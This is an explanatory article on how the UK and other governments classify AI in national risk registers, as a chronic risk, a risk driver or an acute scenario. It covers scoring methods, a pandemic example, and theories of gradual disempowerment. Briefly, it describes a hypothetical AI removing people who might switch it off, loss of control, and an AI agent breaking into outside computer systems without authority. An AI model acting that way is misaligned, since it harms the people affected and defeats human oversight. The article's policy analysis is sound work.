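# How governments classify AI in national risk registers: chronic risk, risk driver or acute scenario

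## How a national risk register works

A national risk register is a government's published list of the most serious emergencies it plans for. Officials write a short scenario for each emergency, estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and plot it on a grid with the others, so that planners can compare a river flood with a terrorist attack or a crash of a bank's computer systems. The UK has published its National Risk Register (NRR) since 2008, and the current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. Under Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, federal departments, provinces, Indigenous organisations and academics also assess hazards together as scenarios, by likelihood and impact.

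Artificial intelligence fits awkwardly into a national risk register. Governments have treated it as a slow trend, as something that worsens other risks, and as a possible emergency in its own right, and the choice determines how officials assess it. The way entries are produced helps explain why the choice is hard. The UK is a good example because its government publishes its method along with the register.

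### What a register is for

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document that government departments and local emergency planners use. The 2023 edition was the first to share the NSRA's structure, content and method, according to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*. That edition was based on a full reassessment, finished in autumn 2022, that drew on 25,000 pieces of data. Officials have since moved to a rolling process, reassessing individual risks as evidence or circumstances change.

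Both documents are for planning, not forecasting. In *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the Cabinet Office's press release for the 2026 edition, officials describe the register as a planning tool for professionals, not a prediction. They pick a range of scenarios that together represent the country's risks, rather than listing everything that could go wrong, and plan for the consequences those scenarios share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land, and lost power or transport. A stockpile or a trained response team is useful after either an attack or an accident, and may also help in an emergency that officials did not list, since its consequences may well be similar to those of a listed one.

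The register is intended for people who prepare for emergencies professionally, including voluntary organisations, businesses (especially operators of power, water and other critical infrastructure) and academics who can challenge the assessments. The public gets separate advice on the government's Prepare website. Much of the register's practical use is local. England has 38 Local Resilience Forums, partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies, and each writes a Community Risk Register for its area. Cumbria's priorities include fuel deliveries to rural communities, and Gloucestershire's include the cybersecurity of local services.

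### Making an entry

Officials begin by consulting experts in government departments, the devolved governments, universities and industry about which risks belong in the NSRA. A risk qualifies for the public register if it would do substantial damage, at a national level, to the UK's safety, security or critical systems. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a short companion to the full document, gives a total of 95, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The linked scenarios appear to be the extra lettered versions on the grid, such as 53b and 53c, two of the three kinds of flooding. The 2025 total was 89. For the 2026 edition, officials added seven, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure and on water infrastructure, and removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, because the UK now depends less on that gas.

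Each risk has an owner. In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office describes a "lead government department" model. The department with day-to-day responsibility for a sector identifies the serious risks in it, assesses their likelihood and impact, and makes sure that response and recovery plans exist. It is given this role because it already has the expertise, relationships and powers. The model therefore works most easily for subjects that a department is already responsible for.

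The owner, with the help of experts, writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after highly unlikely extremes are discarded. Preparing for an average flood would leave planners short of resources in a bad one, and preparing for the worst imaginable flood would be too expensive, so the scenario sets a quantified level between the two. For river flooding, planners assume an event that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. If two versions of a risk would need substantially different plans, the owner writes a scenario for each.

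The scores apply to the scenario as written, not to the subject in general. The likelihood of "pandemic" in the register is the chance of the particular pandemic that the risk's owner has described. A milder scenario would usually get a higher likelihood and a lower impact, and a more extreme one the reverse.

Likelihood is the percentage chance that the scenario will occur at least once within a set period. Officials assign that percentage to one of five bands. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) matches the bands to the terms British intelligence analysts use for probability, known as the PHIA (Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment) yardstick.

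| Likelihood score | Chance of the scenario within the period | Intelligence analysts' wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | under 0.2% | remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | remote chance |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | remote chance |
| 4 | 5 to 25% | highly unlikely |
| 5 | over 25% | anything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |

The upper limit of each band is about five times that of the band below it, so very rare and fairly rare events fit on one scale. This also makes the labels sound odd, as in the 2026 guide, where the government labels a 5 to 25% chance "High" while analysts call the same range "highly unlikely". Both terms are correct in context, because nearly everything in the register is improbable and a score of 4 is high only relative to the other scores.

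Officials estimate a risk's likelihood differently depending on whether anyone intends the harm. For non-malicious risks, such as storms, accidents and disease, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, there is often no series of past cases to count, so assessors weigh the intent and capability of possible attackers and the vulnerability of their targets. They then convert the result into a single percentage so that both kinds of risk can go on the same grid. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, one new entry for 2026 describes a sophisticated attack on one or more colocation data centres, buildings where many companies keep their servers, and officials put its likelihood at 5 to 25%.

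Officials also assess non-malicious risks over five years but malicious ones over two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The government introduced the five-year period in the 2023 edition, when it judged that it could look further ahead at accidents and natural hazards with confidence. Because the periods differ, percentages on the grid are not directly comparable between the two types of risk. If a flood and a cyber attack both have a 25% chance on the grid, and the yearly chance stays constant, the flood has about a 5.6% chance each year and the cyber attack about 13%, nearly two and a half times as high.

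For impact, the owner scores the scenario on seven dimensions:

- human welfare, which takes in deaths, casualties (including illness and harm to mental health) and the need for evacuation and shelter;
- behaviour, meaning changes in what people do and the level of public outrage;
- essential services, from transport, healthcare and education to food, water, energy and finance;
- the economy, including working hours lost;
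- the environment;
- security, which covers the police, armed forces, borders and criminal justice;
- the international order, including the UK's relations abroad and breaches of international law.

Each dimension gets a score from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm that the scenario could foreseeably cause. Harm inside the UK counts for most, even when the event happens overseas. The government then reduces the seven scores to one overall score from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Its accounts of this step differ a little. In 2025 it wrote that it combines the scores, and in the 2026 guide it describes the overall score as driven by the most severe consequences across the seven, which leaves the exact weighting unclear. For three indicators the UK government gave example thresholds in the 2025 register:

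| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2 Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 Catastrophic | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

The casualty bands overlap as printed. The lowest presumably should end at 16, since the ceilings above it rise by a factor of five each time. The 2026 edition seems to keep the same scale. Infosecurity Magazine reports that "moderate" in that edition means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, which matches the third row.

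Departments might score their own risks too favourably or miss something, so panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, review the submissions. The panels add missing information, point out uncertainty, help to resolve inconsistent impact scores and identify long-term trends that form the background to a risk. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials set up separate groups for the assessment behind the 2023 edition. These covered themes such as cyber, types of impact such as environmental damage, and the effects on vulnerable people. Effects on vulnerable people have no score of their own, but departments gather qualitative evidence about them alongside the seven dimensions.

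Officials then place the risk on a five-by-five matrix of likelihood against impact. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step up represents a multiple of the one below. Officials also rate their confidence in each score, based on the quality of the evidence, their assumptions and outside events that might change the assessment. In the register entry, they draw lines out from the plotted dot to show the uncertainty, which can be large. For the new entry on digital outages, Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic.

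The public grid is less detailed than the classified one. The government merges some of its most sensitive risks into groups and plots each group at the average of its members' scores, so the single dot for conventional attacks on infrastructure represents several attacks. The grid also plots events one at a time. When an MP asked in March 2026 about extreme weather, cyber attacks and supply chain failures striking together, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) answered in *National Security* that the government encourages policy makers to identify linked and compound risks at every update.

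### A worked entry: the pandemic

The pandemic entry goes through all of these steps and has more published detail than most. For years its scenario was an influenza pandemic. After COVID-19 the government replaced that with a more general scenario, in which an unknown pathogen causes the disease and planners do not assume how it spreads. It might spread by the respiratory route, by mouth, through blood or sexual contact, by touch, or through carriers such as mosquitoes.

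The scenario is an unmitigated pandemic in which half the population falls ill. Of those who fall ill, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. In the 2023 entry, the Cabinet Office put the emergency stage at nine months or more, possibly in several waves. An internal assessment that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made public estimates that about 1.34 million people would need hospital care and about 840,000 would die. These figures correspond to 33.5 million people falling ill, half of a population of 67 million.

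A planning paper from November 2022, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), shows that the 2020 NSRA was based on 85% of the population being infected, with only 50% developing symptoms, and a quarter of hospital patients needing the highest levels of critical care. On those figures, about 335,000 people would need such care during the pandemic. Numbers like these make a scenario useful to a hospital or a supplier, but they are still assumptions. The government states in its 2026 guide that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower, depending on the pathogen.

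Officials assess the likelihood of a natural pandemic over five years because nobody intends it. They put the chance at 5 to 25%, which gives a likelihood score of 4. The impact score is 5, or catastrophic, and the scenario's deaths alone are more than 800 times the threshold for that score. An event with 1,001 deaths would also score 5, and this coarseness matters again when officials score AI. The only other risk in the same cell of the 2026 grid is the failure of water infrastructure, whose impact score officials raised to 5 after further analysis of its effects on essential services.

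Planners work from the scenario. The 2026 guide asks businesses to review how they would cope with long staff absences and broken international supply chains, and asks charities to be ready to help with vaccination and practical care. The Cabinet Office reports that the government has also run the UK's largest ever national pandemic exercise.

### Acute and chronic risks

Everything so far concerns acute risks, such as fires, floods and terrorist attacks, which the UK government defines in the 2026 guide as "Discrete, time bound events that require a sudden emergency response". Dan Jarvis (2025) added in *Climate Change*, another written answer to an MP, that the register's events are "likely to occur over the next two-five years". "Likely" is loose wording, because the register counts a 5% chance as high, but the two-to-five-year horizon is accurate and excludes distant risks as well as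 slow ones.

The guide describes chronic risks as "Continuous, long term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security, or way of life". Climate change is the standard example, and antimicrobial resistance, in which infections evolve to survive the drugs that treat them, is another. The register included chronic risks until its 2020 edition. The government then removed them, partly to keep the document usable for emergency planners and partly because the scoring method, which estimates the percentage chance that a risk will occur at least once in five years, is poorly suited to risks already under way. Chronic risks also call for policy changes over years rather than the emergency operation an acute risk requires. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) now covers 26 of them, using a separate method.

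Chronic and acute risks overlap. A chronic risk can make acute ones more likely or more serious. For example, a warming climate brings more floods, and antibiotic resistance means that more patients die of secondary bacterial infections during a pandemic. The same subject can also be listed as both. In 2025 the government included animal disease and plant pests among its chronic risks, while that year's register had acute entries for outbreaks of foot and mouth disease and of *Xylella fastidiosa*, a plant pest. The Cabinet Office also describes a pandemic as having a "chronic stage" after the emergency is over.

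AI has features of a chronic risk, a risk driver and an acute scenario. Its capabilities and uses grow year by year, and the Cabinet Office writes of large, overlapping risks to the economy, jobs and social trust that have no starting date. Its growth also raises the likelihood or impact of risks already registered under other names. In its 2026 guide, the government notes that AI can automate the launching of cyber attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lowers the barrier to carrying them out. AI might also cause a sudden catastrophe. The example people raise most directly is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and nobody can readily correct or stop them. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government keeps all its risks under review,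 and that the 2025 register refers to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk.

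## Sorting the harms of AI before classifying them

In that exchange, the MP asked about loss of control, an event that could begin on a particular day, but Jarvis answered about AI in general. Officials cannot estimate the chance that AI will occur in the next five years, because it is a technology.

The harms of AI also vary widely. The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a 2023 paper by government scientists that is not official policy, covers mass disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks, easier access to harmful information, biased decisions and an existential threat, meaning one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The scientists had too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, though many experts thought it highly unlikely. Biased loan decisions and existential threats need different plans and different departments.

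Part of the trouble is the word "risk". As the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, points out, people use it for an unwanted event, for the cause of such an event, for its probability, and for the probability multiplied by the cost. A register lists events. AI is a risk mainly in the sense of a cause, so officials have to name the harms it might bring about before they can classify anything. They can then ask four questions about each harm:

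- Is there a moment when it happens?
- Would emergency services or a crisis committee act?
- Is AI the source, or does it worsen a risk already listed?
- Does the harm build up until it crosses a threshold?

A harm that happens at an identifiable moment and needs an emergency response is probably an acute scenario, while one with neither feature is probably a chronic risk. If AI mainly worsens a risk already on the register, officials can record it as a driver of that risk. A harm that builds to a threshold may need a chronic entry now and an acute scenario for when it crosses that threshold.

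*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts harms another way, by six properties that include whether anyone intends the harm, whether one system or many produce it, and whether the pathway to it is linear. This helps researchers compare risks, but three of the six properties are "variable" for gradual loss of control, which does not help an official choose a type of register entry.

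### Is there a moment when it happens?

A likelihood score only makes sense for an event that either occurs or does not. Much of the writing on existential risk also treats catastrophe as this kind of event. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be a single decisive event in *The Precipice* (2020), and she calls this view the decisive hypothesis. In its best-known illustration, a highly capable AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources and removes the people who might switch it off.

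Gradual disempowerment is the main counterexample. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. That dependence gives them a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. In the United States, labour income is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%.

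If AI does most of the work, people lose influence over both the economy and the state. Their wages shrink, and with them their influence as consumers. A state that taxes the profits of AI companies has less need of its citizens' goodwill than one that taxes their pay. The economic effects also spread to politics, because companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion. Eventually people can no longer steer the outcome, even though no AI system has rebelled or suddenly become more capable.

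Disempowerment by AI would be hard to date. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may stay prosperous through investments or state benefits while GDP grows, so the usual statistics would look healthy. In the harsher version, people gradually become unable to afford land, energy or food.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out conflict. Their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real societies organise, strike, legislate and change their minds, so a trend may reverse or break suddenly. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause such a break before the technology arrives, much as a bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money.

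The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that competition would displace those who held out. Neither side has much evidence beyond historical analogy, and neither offers a probability. Still, Jedlička's point matters for a register, because a trend with no identifiable moment of crisis may still lead to an emergency.

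### Would emergency services or a crisis committee act?

Some harms happen on a specific date but need no emergency response, such as a court ruling that makes thousands of automated decisions unlawful. Other harms are grave but never seem urgent. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) introduced the term "creeping crisis" for these. According to the definition reproduced by the EUSBSR, the EU's strategy for the Baltic Sea region, such a crisis threatens widely shared values or life-sustaining systems, develops over time and space, and gives warning through earlier, smaller events. Public attention to it comes and goes, and the authorities deal with it only in part.

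A creeping crisis has no clear beginning or end, and its apparent peak may turn out to be an early stage. In an ordinary crisis, by contrast, nearly everyone agrees that something urgent is happening. *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* (Swedish Defence University, 2021) gives climate change, pandemics, multi-drug resistant bacteria, migration and cyber threats as examples of creeping crises.

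Encompass' *The twilight zone between crisis and risk management* describes threats that risk assessors pass over because they cannot define them precisely or estimate the consequences, and that crisis managers turn away because nothing has yet reached the threshold for a crisis. An AI harm could easily be missed in the same way.

Using the response as a test has two problems. First, it partly measures what governments are ready for. A harm may fail simply because nobody has trained a team to deal with it, and its absence from the register then helps to keep things that way. Officials can avoid this by asking whether a rapid response would do any good, whether or not one exists today. Second, the concept of the creeping crisis is very wide. Pandemics and cyber attacks are on the Swedish list and also on the UK's register of acute risks. Officials therefore cannot use the label to decide where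 an entry belongs, though it can warn them that a harm is about to be left out of every document.

### Is AI the source, or does it worsen something else?

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) restate Ord's distinction between a risk and a risk factor in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. A risk factor is a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself, but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or reduces our ability to respond to one.

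Ord measures a risk factor by estimating how much lower existential risk would be without it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he guesses that eliminating any chance of war between great powers would cut this century's existential risk by about a tenth. He puts the total risk at one in six, so the war factor accounts for roughly one in 60. That is far more than he attributes to asteroids, even though a war might well leave humanity alive.

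Officials can do the same subtraction for each entry in a register by asking how much less likely or less harmful the event would be without AI. The reductions calculated for different causes cannot simply be added, because causes overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious cyber attack has a 12% chance. Without AI tools the chance would be 8%, with better-maintained computers 6%, and with both changes 4%. Removing AI tools lowers the chance by four percentage points and better maintenance lowers it by six, but the two together lower it by eight rather than ten.

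Ord is wary of scenarios in which two rare disasters coincide, because two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance will both happen only 1 time in 10,000. He finds it more plausible that a common condition slightly raises a large risk. AI fits that description better than most candidates because people already use it widely, so officials don't need to multiply the added risk by a small chance that AI will arrive.

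There are several objections to the distinction:

- It can become too loose. Ord himself describes the idea as dangerous, because almost anything worthwhile, such as better education, affects existential risk a little, and people could use that to justify whatever they already wanted to work on.
- It depends on who is asking. In a comment on *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum discussion, one reader argues that someone working on biological policy will treat war between great powers as an outside factor, while a person working on preventing nuclear war will treat bioterrorism as one. In the same way a health department may see AI as a factor in outbreaks, and a technology department may see it as the risk.
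- It gives no rule for combining the two roles. The four authors of *A Critique of The Precipice* imagine one person who puts AI first because of its high direct probability, and another who puts nuclear war first partly because it makes other catastrophes more likely. They cannot find anything in Ord's chapter that would settle the argument.

Disaster researchers distinguish between hazard, vulnerability and exposure, and *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) applies these terms to existential risk. A hazard is the thing that does the damage, such as a flood. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do damage, and exposure is how far people or systems are in its way. The paper argues that research on existential risk has concentrated on hazards and neglected the other two. AI is sometimes the hazard, but it can also create a vulnerability. If a hospital cannot work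 without an AI system, for example, the hazard might be an ordinary power cut.

These three categories are easiest to separate for natural events, because a storm strikes regardless of how vulnerable a place is. Attackers look for weak points, so a vulnerability can also increase the number of attacks. The categories are still useful to officials, who would overlook dependence on AI if they asked only whether AI is a source of risk or worsens a listed one.

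### Does the harm build up until it crosses a threshold?

The strongest reason to distrust the line between acute and chronic is that slow change can end in a sudden event. Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor, and to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

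Her illustration is set in 2040, after manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights have all grown worse. An AI-driven cyber attack then shuts down power grids on three continents, and markets that were already unstable crash. People who no longer trust the news cannot agree on what is happening, protests turn into riots, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A resilient society might have contained the same blackout.

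Both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues are gradual, so the difference between them is easy to miss. Kasirzadeh's ends on a particular day, with a kind of event that registers already list, whereas the one Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no trigger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* conflates the two. It defines gradual loss of control by a critical event that triggers catastrophe, but the event it gives is the displacement of human labour, which could take decades.

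Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She replies that the complexity is real and is a reason to build monitoring that detects when a system nears a critical point. This is a reasonable research programme, but she does not try to say where the thresholds are, and without one officials cannot date the collapse or estimate its probability. They can still record the build-up and write a scenario for the trigger. Jedlička's objection applies here too, since public opposition might halt the accumulation well before any threshold, and Kasirzadeh's own diagram allows for temporary recoveries.

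### Five harms

The table gives short answers for five harms that people commonly attribute to AI.

| Harm | Is there a moment? | Emergency response? | AI's part | Builds to a threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-written fraud | For each victim, not for the country | No | Worsens a listed chronic risk | Unclear |
| Job displacement | No | No | Source | Disputed |
| An AI agent entering outside systems without authority | Yes | Depends on the system | Source, with effects like a listed risk | Not necessarily |
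| Many services failing because they rely on one model | Yes | Yes, if essential services stop | A shared weakness, and sometimes the source | Yes |
| AI help to someone planning a biological attack | For the attack, not for the help | Yes, to the attack | Worsens a listed risk | Possibly |

Fraud is the simplest harm to sort. Police and banks deal with it case by case, and the UK government already lists fraud and illicit finance among its chronic risks, partly because new technology keeps giving criminals new methods. AI is therefore a driver of a chronic risk here. Fraud could conceivably cross a threshold, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where fake messages imitate trusted people so well that private communication stops being reliable. However, it is difficult to say what emergency would follow, and until someone can describe one, there is no acute scenario to put on the grid.

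Job displacement looks chronic on the first two questions, and its effects may begin before any machine replaces anyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon make worthless, which speeds up the replacement. How displacement ends is disputed. If Jedlička is right about social conflict, it could lead to riots or political upheaval. These would happen on specific dates and need the police, but officials could plan for them as public disorder, whatever their cause, and the displacement itself would remain chronic.

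The answers to these questions start to conflict when the harm comes from an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools with little supervision. Suppose a company gives an agent a task and the agent breaks into another organisation's computers along the way. The intrusion happens at an identifiable moment, though the victim may not discover it for weeks. Whether anyone calls a crisis committee depends on whether the computers belong to a small retailer or an electricity network. AI is both the source of the harm, since no person ordered the intrusion, and a driver of an existing risk, since stolen data and stopped services are also the results of cyber attacks, which are already on the register.

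Under the UK's rule, whether an intrusion by an AI agent needs its own scenario depends on whether the plans for it would differ substantially from those for an intrusion by a criminal. Much of the recovery would be the same. The first hours might differ, because there is no criminal to negotiate with or deter, and the quickest remedy may be for the company that runs the agent to shut it down, if it knows that the agent is responsible and can find every copy. The case for a separate scenario therefore depends on how different those first hours would be, and it is strongest for a severe intrusion that nobody can easily stop.

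For services that rely on one AI model, the four questions give conflicting answers because they concern two stages of the same harm. Dependence builds up quietly as hospitals, banks and local councils buy products that run on the same underlying model. Then a faulty update or a data centre failure stops them all at once. The UK government's list of chronic risks already includes reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of a few global technology companies, and its 2026 register has the new entry for digital outages. Each document covers only part of the problem. The outage scenario needs an assumption about how many services share a model, and that number comes from analysing the chronic risk.

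A biological attack is an acute scenario, and governments plan for it whether or not the attacker uses AI. The help AI gives an attacker has no visible moment, and the emergency services would respond to a release in much the same way without it. But AI might increase the number of people able to carry out an attack. Ord argues in the 80,000 Hours interview, about biological tools in general, that if 100 times as many people acquire a dangerous ability, we can infer very little about future misuse from how rare it was in the past. Officials could leave the scenario unchanged while its likelihood rose, so AI belongs in the reasoning behind the likelihood score.

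Sorting harms can create what Kasirzadeh calls a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate lists of social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where harm accumulates unnoticed. In her 2040 scenario, each harm looks manageable alone, so an official who had divided them among five departments might see nothing alarming. The UK government partly addresses this by mapping which chronic and acute risks are most likely to interact and suggesting that organisations combine several in one exercise. Its example combines AI-designed ransomware with a shortage of skilled cyber staff. This is a sensible remedy, provided somebody considers the risks together after they have been sorted.

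### Climate change and antimicrobial resistance

Officials have already dealt with two trends that also worsen emergencies, climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The UK lists both as chronic risks, and the UK Health Security Agency also considers them in its assessment of health emergencies.

UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers only the acute form of each risk, so it excludes chronic conditions such as cancer and diabetes. But its 22 risks include extreme heat and a scenario in which growing drug resistance causes more illness, using drug-resistant gonorrhoea as the example. A rise in resistant infections has no clear start, so UKHSA is defining a discrete event loosely, presumably because a surge in cases would need an organised response.

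Analysts also used the trends of climate change and antimicrobial resistance to help identify hazards that are likely to change. They then listed the forces at work in every scenario, such as health technology and people's behaviour, and made assumptions about how each would develop over five years to produce a severe case. A trend can therefore have its own chronic entry, supply assumptions for other scenarios, and have an acute scenario where it produces one. Officials could treat AI the same way instead of choosing a single label for the whole subject.

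The comparison of AI with climate change and drug resistance has limits. Scientists have long records of temperature and of the share of infections that resist a drug, but in 2023 government scientists found no universally agreed metrics for the dangerous characteristics of frontier AI. Climate change causes emergencies through familiar events such as floods and heatwaves, whereas an AI agent can cause one directly. Drug resistance is closer to AI in this respect, because the resistant bacterium is itself the hazard.

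Loss of control is the hardest harm to fit into this pattern. UKHSA wrote no scenario for "Disease X", a hypothetical new pathogen, because it judged its method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. It expects such a disease would probably resemble one of its existing scenarios. The National Risk Register, by contrast, includes a score for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. Officials could cite either precedent for AI, but they can estimate the likelihood of a pandemic from centuries of past ones, while the record of AI systems acting outside human control is very short.

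## Classifying AI as a chronic risk

The UK government classified AI as a chronic risk in August 2023, in the first edition of its risk register to cover only acute risks. The classification officially recognised AI as a national risk but kept it out of the register's risk matrix. The government did not publish an assessment of AI as a chronic risk until almost two years later.

### Dropped, or listed for the first time?

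Journalists disagreed about what the government had done. Owen (2023) reported in Civil Service World that the government had removed AI from the register, along with climate change, serious and organised crime and antimicrobial resistance. Tech Monitor (2023) reported that AI was in the register for the first time. CSO (2023), under the headline *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security*, reported that the government had officially classed AI as a security threat for the first time.

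The grid in HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020) has 38 numbered risks or groups of risks, none of them about AI. AI appears instead in a passage on long-term trends, where officials expect it, along with quantum technologies, to change how the economy functions and how people work. They say much of the change may be beneficial, and that they did not assess the likelihood or impact of any of these trends. AI therefore had no entry or score that could be removed in 2023, although the register had already mentioned it.

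The word "dropped" probably comes from the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), which describes climate change, antimicrobial resistance, serious and organised crime and AI as examples of chronic risks "previously found in the NRR". That is loosely true of all four, but only antimicrobial resistance and serious and organised crime were on the 2020 grid. Climate change and AI were trends without scores. CSO's version is the most accurate, because AI moved from a passing mention to a named class of national risk in 2023. CSO also pointed out that the government had not assessed in detail how AI could threaten the country.

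The 2023 text on AI is short and a little tentative. Officials wrote that advances in AI have implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", such as an increase in harmful misinformation and disinformation, or reduced economic competitiveness if the country handled AI badly. Neither is a sudden emergency, so the text gives no example of an acute risk. The next half page or so is mostly about the opportunities of AI and the government's plans, including a global summit on AI safety and a central team to identify and monitor AI risks.

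### Why the register kept only emergencies

UK officials separated chronic risks from acute ones mainly to help emergency planners. They first did so in the classified assessment of 2022, after spending two years reviewing their methods while the Royal Academy of Engineering challenged their work from outside. The public register followed the classified assessment.

The argument depends on who can act. A Local Resilience Forum can rehearse an evacuation or arrange emergency shelter, but it can do little about biased lending software or a shrinking tax base. Those problems need changes in law, spending or strategy, made by people who do not work from a list of emergencies. This is a good reason to keep AI as a whole out of a planner's handbook. A particular AI event may still belong there, since a planner could use a scenario for it as easily as one for a flood.

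An older criticism of the register also supports a separate process. Resilience First (2021) reported that researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had examined the government's approach before the 2020 edition came out. At that time, the register gave the likelihood of a scenario within the next year. The researchers thought emerging risks that were unlikely to occur in that year might get too little attention, which they saw as a lesson of COVID-19. They also doubted whether the department that owns a risk should decide what counts as a "reasonable" worst case.

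The 2023 move to a five-year horizon for non-malicious risks partly addressed this, and a separate assessment with a longer horizon could address more of it. But the researchers wanted uncertain risks to get more attention, and moving those risks into another document may give them less, particularly before that document exists. From August 2023 until July 2025, AI was officially a chronic risk, but there was no published assessment of chronic risks. At the start of that period, the trade magazine Professional Security regretted that the government had not updated its account of such serious risks in the new edition.

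### How the Chronic Risks Analysis works

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, jointly developed the method for the Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA). The UK government describes the CRA as its first bespoke assessment of medium to long-term risks. Officials chose the 26 risks by consulting experts inside and outside government. They have published chapters on 25 of them, and the other, end-to-end encryption, is still under review.

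The UK government dropped the register's scores in the CRA because, it says, chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". It does not explain why these properties have that effect, but each suggests a difficulty.

The register's grid of likelihood and impact is poorly suited to enduring risks, because they are already under way. In the 2023 register, antimicrobial resistance causes an estimated 7,600 deaths a year in the UK and serious and organised crime costs at least £37 billion a year, both within the register's catastrophic range. If officials scored this continuing harm, both risks would have a likelihood of 100% and stay in the top right corner of the grid. Antimicrobial resistance would remain there even if deaths from resistant infections fell by half.

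A systemic risk does much of its damage through other risks. For example, a death from a drug-resistant infection during a pandemic could count towards either antimicrobial resistance or the pandemic. The overlap is worse for AI because fraud, cyber crime and disinformation all have their own chapters in the CRA.

These difficulties are a stronger argument against scoring likelihood than against measuring harm. The government could have published an estimate of yearly deaths or costs for each chronic risk, as it already had for drug resistance and organised crime, without giving a probability. It would have had little to publish for AI, though, which may better explain the missing number.

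Instead of scoring, officials took each risk through three stages:

1. **Evidence.** They gathered published research on the present state of the risk and had experts in government and universities challenge it. For AI the sources run from an academic paper on how models improve with more computing power to an article in *The Economist* about competition between AI companies.
2. **Futures work.** They looked for scenarios that the government had already written. Where none existed, they held workshops at which people generated ideas about how the risk might develop. The results appear in each chapter as short-term trajectories and longer-term uncertainties, with no probabilities.
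3. **Impact mapping.** They worked out which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another, and marked whether each connection makes the other risk worse or weaker.

The impact map comes closest to a ranking. Officials counted the connections and found that challenges to international institutions directly affect more risks and vulnerabilities than anything else on the list. State threats have the most connections in total, including 11 to acute risks. The officials do not name AI among either the most or the least connected risks. One weakness of the count is that it gives a connection that might kill thousands of people the same weight as one that causes inconvenience.

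The CRA also includes an exercise for businesses and other organisations that partly takes the place of a worst-case scenario. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short stories about how they might combine. It chooses the most challenging story and works out the consequences on a "futures wheel", a diagram whose rings represent two to three, three to five, and five to 20 years ahead. The group then lists what to change, continue and close down, and selects three priorities.

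In the exercise, each organisation invents its own future, whereas a reasonable worst-case scenario for a pandemic gives every hospital and supplier the same number of patients to plan from. A bank and a health trust could therefore both do the exercise carefully and prepare for quite different effects of AI. Facilitators are advised to ask people not to limit themselves to what seems likely, but also to bring the group back if it becomes too utopian or dystopian, since the future will most likely be a mixture. That is sensible for a strategy meeting, but it may lead people to discard the extreme outcomes that worry AI researchers most.

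### The chapter on AI

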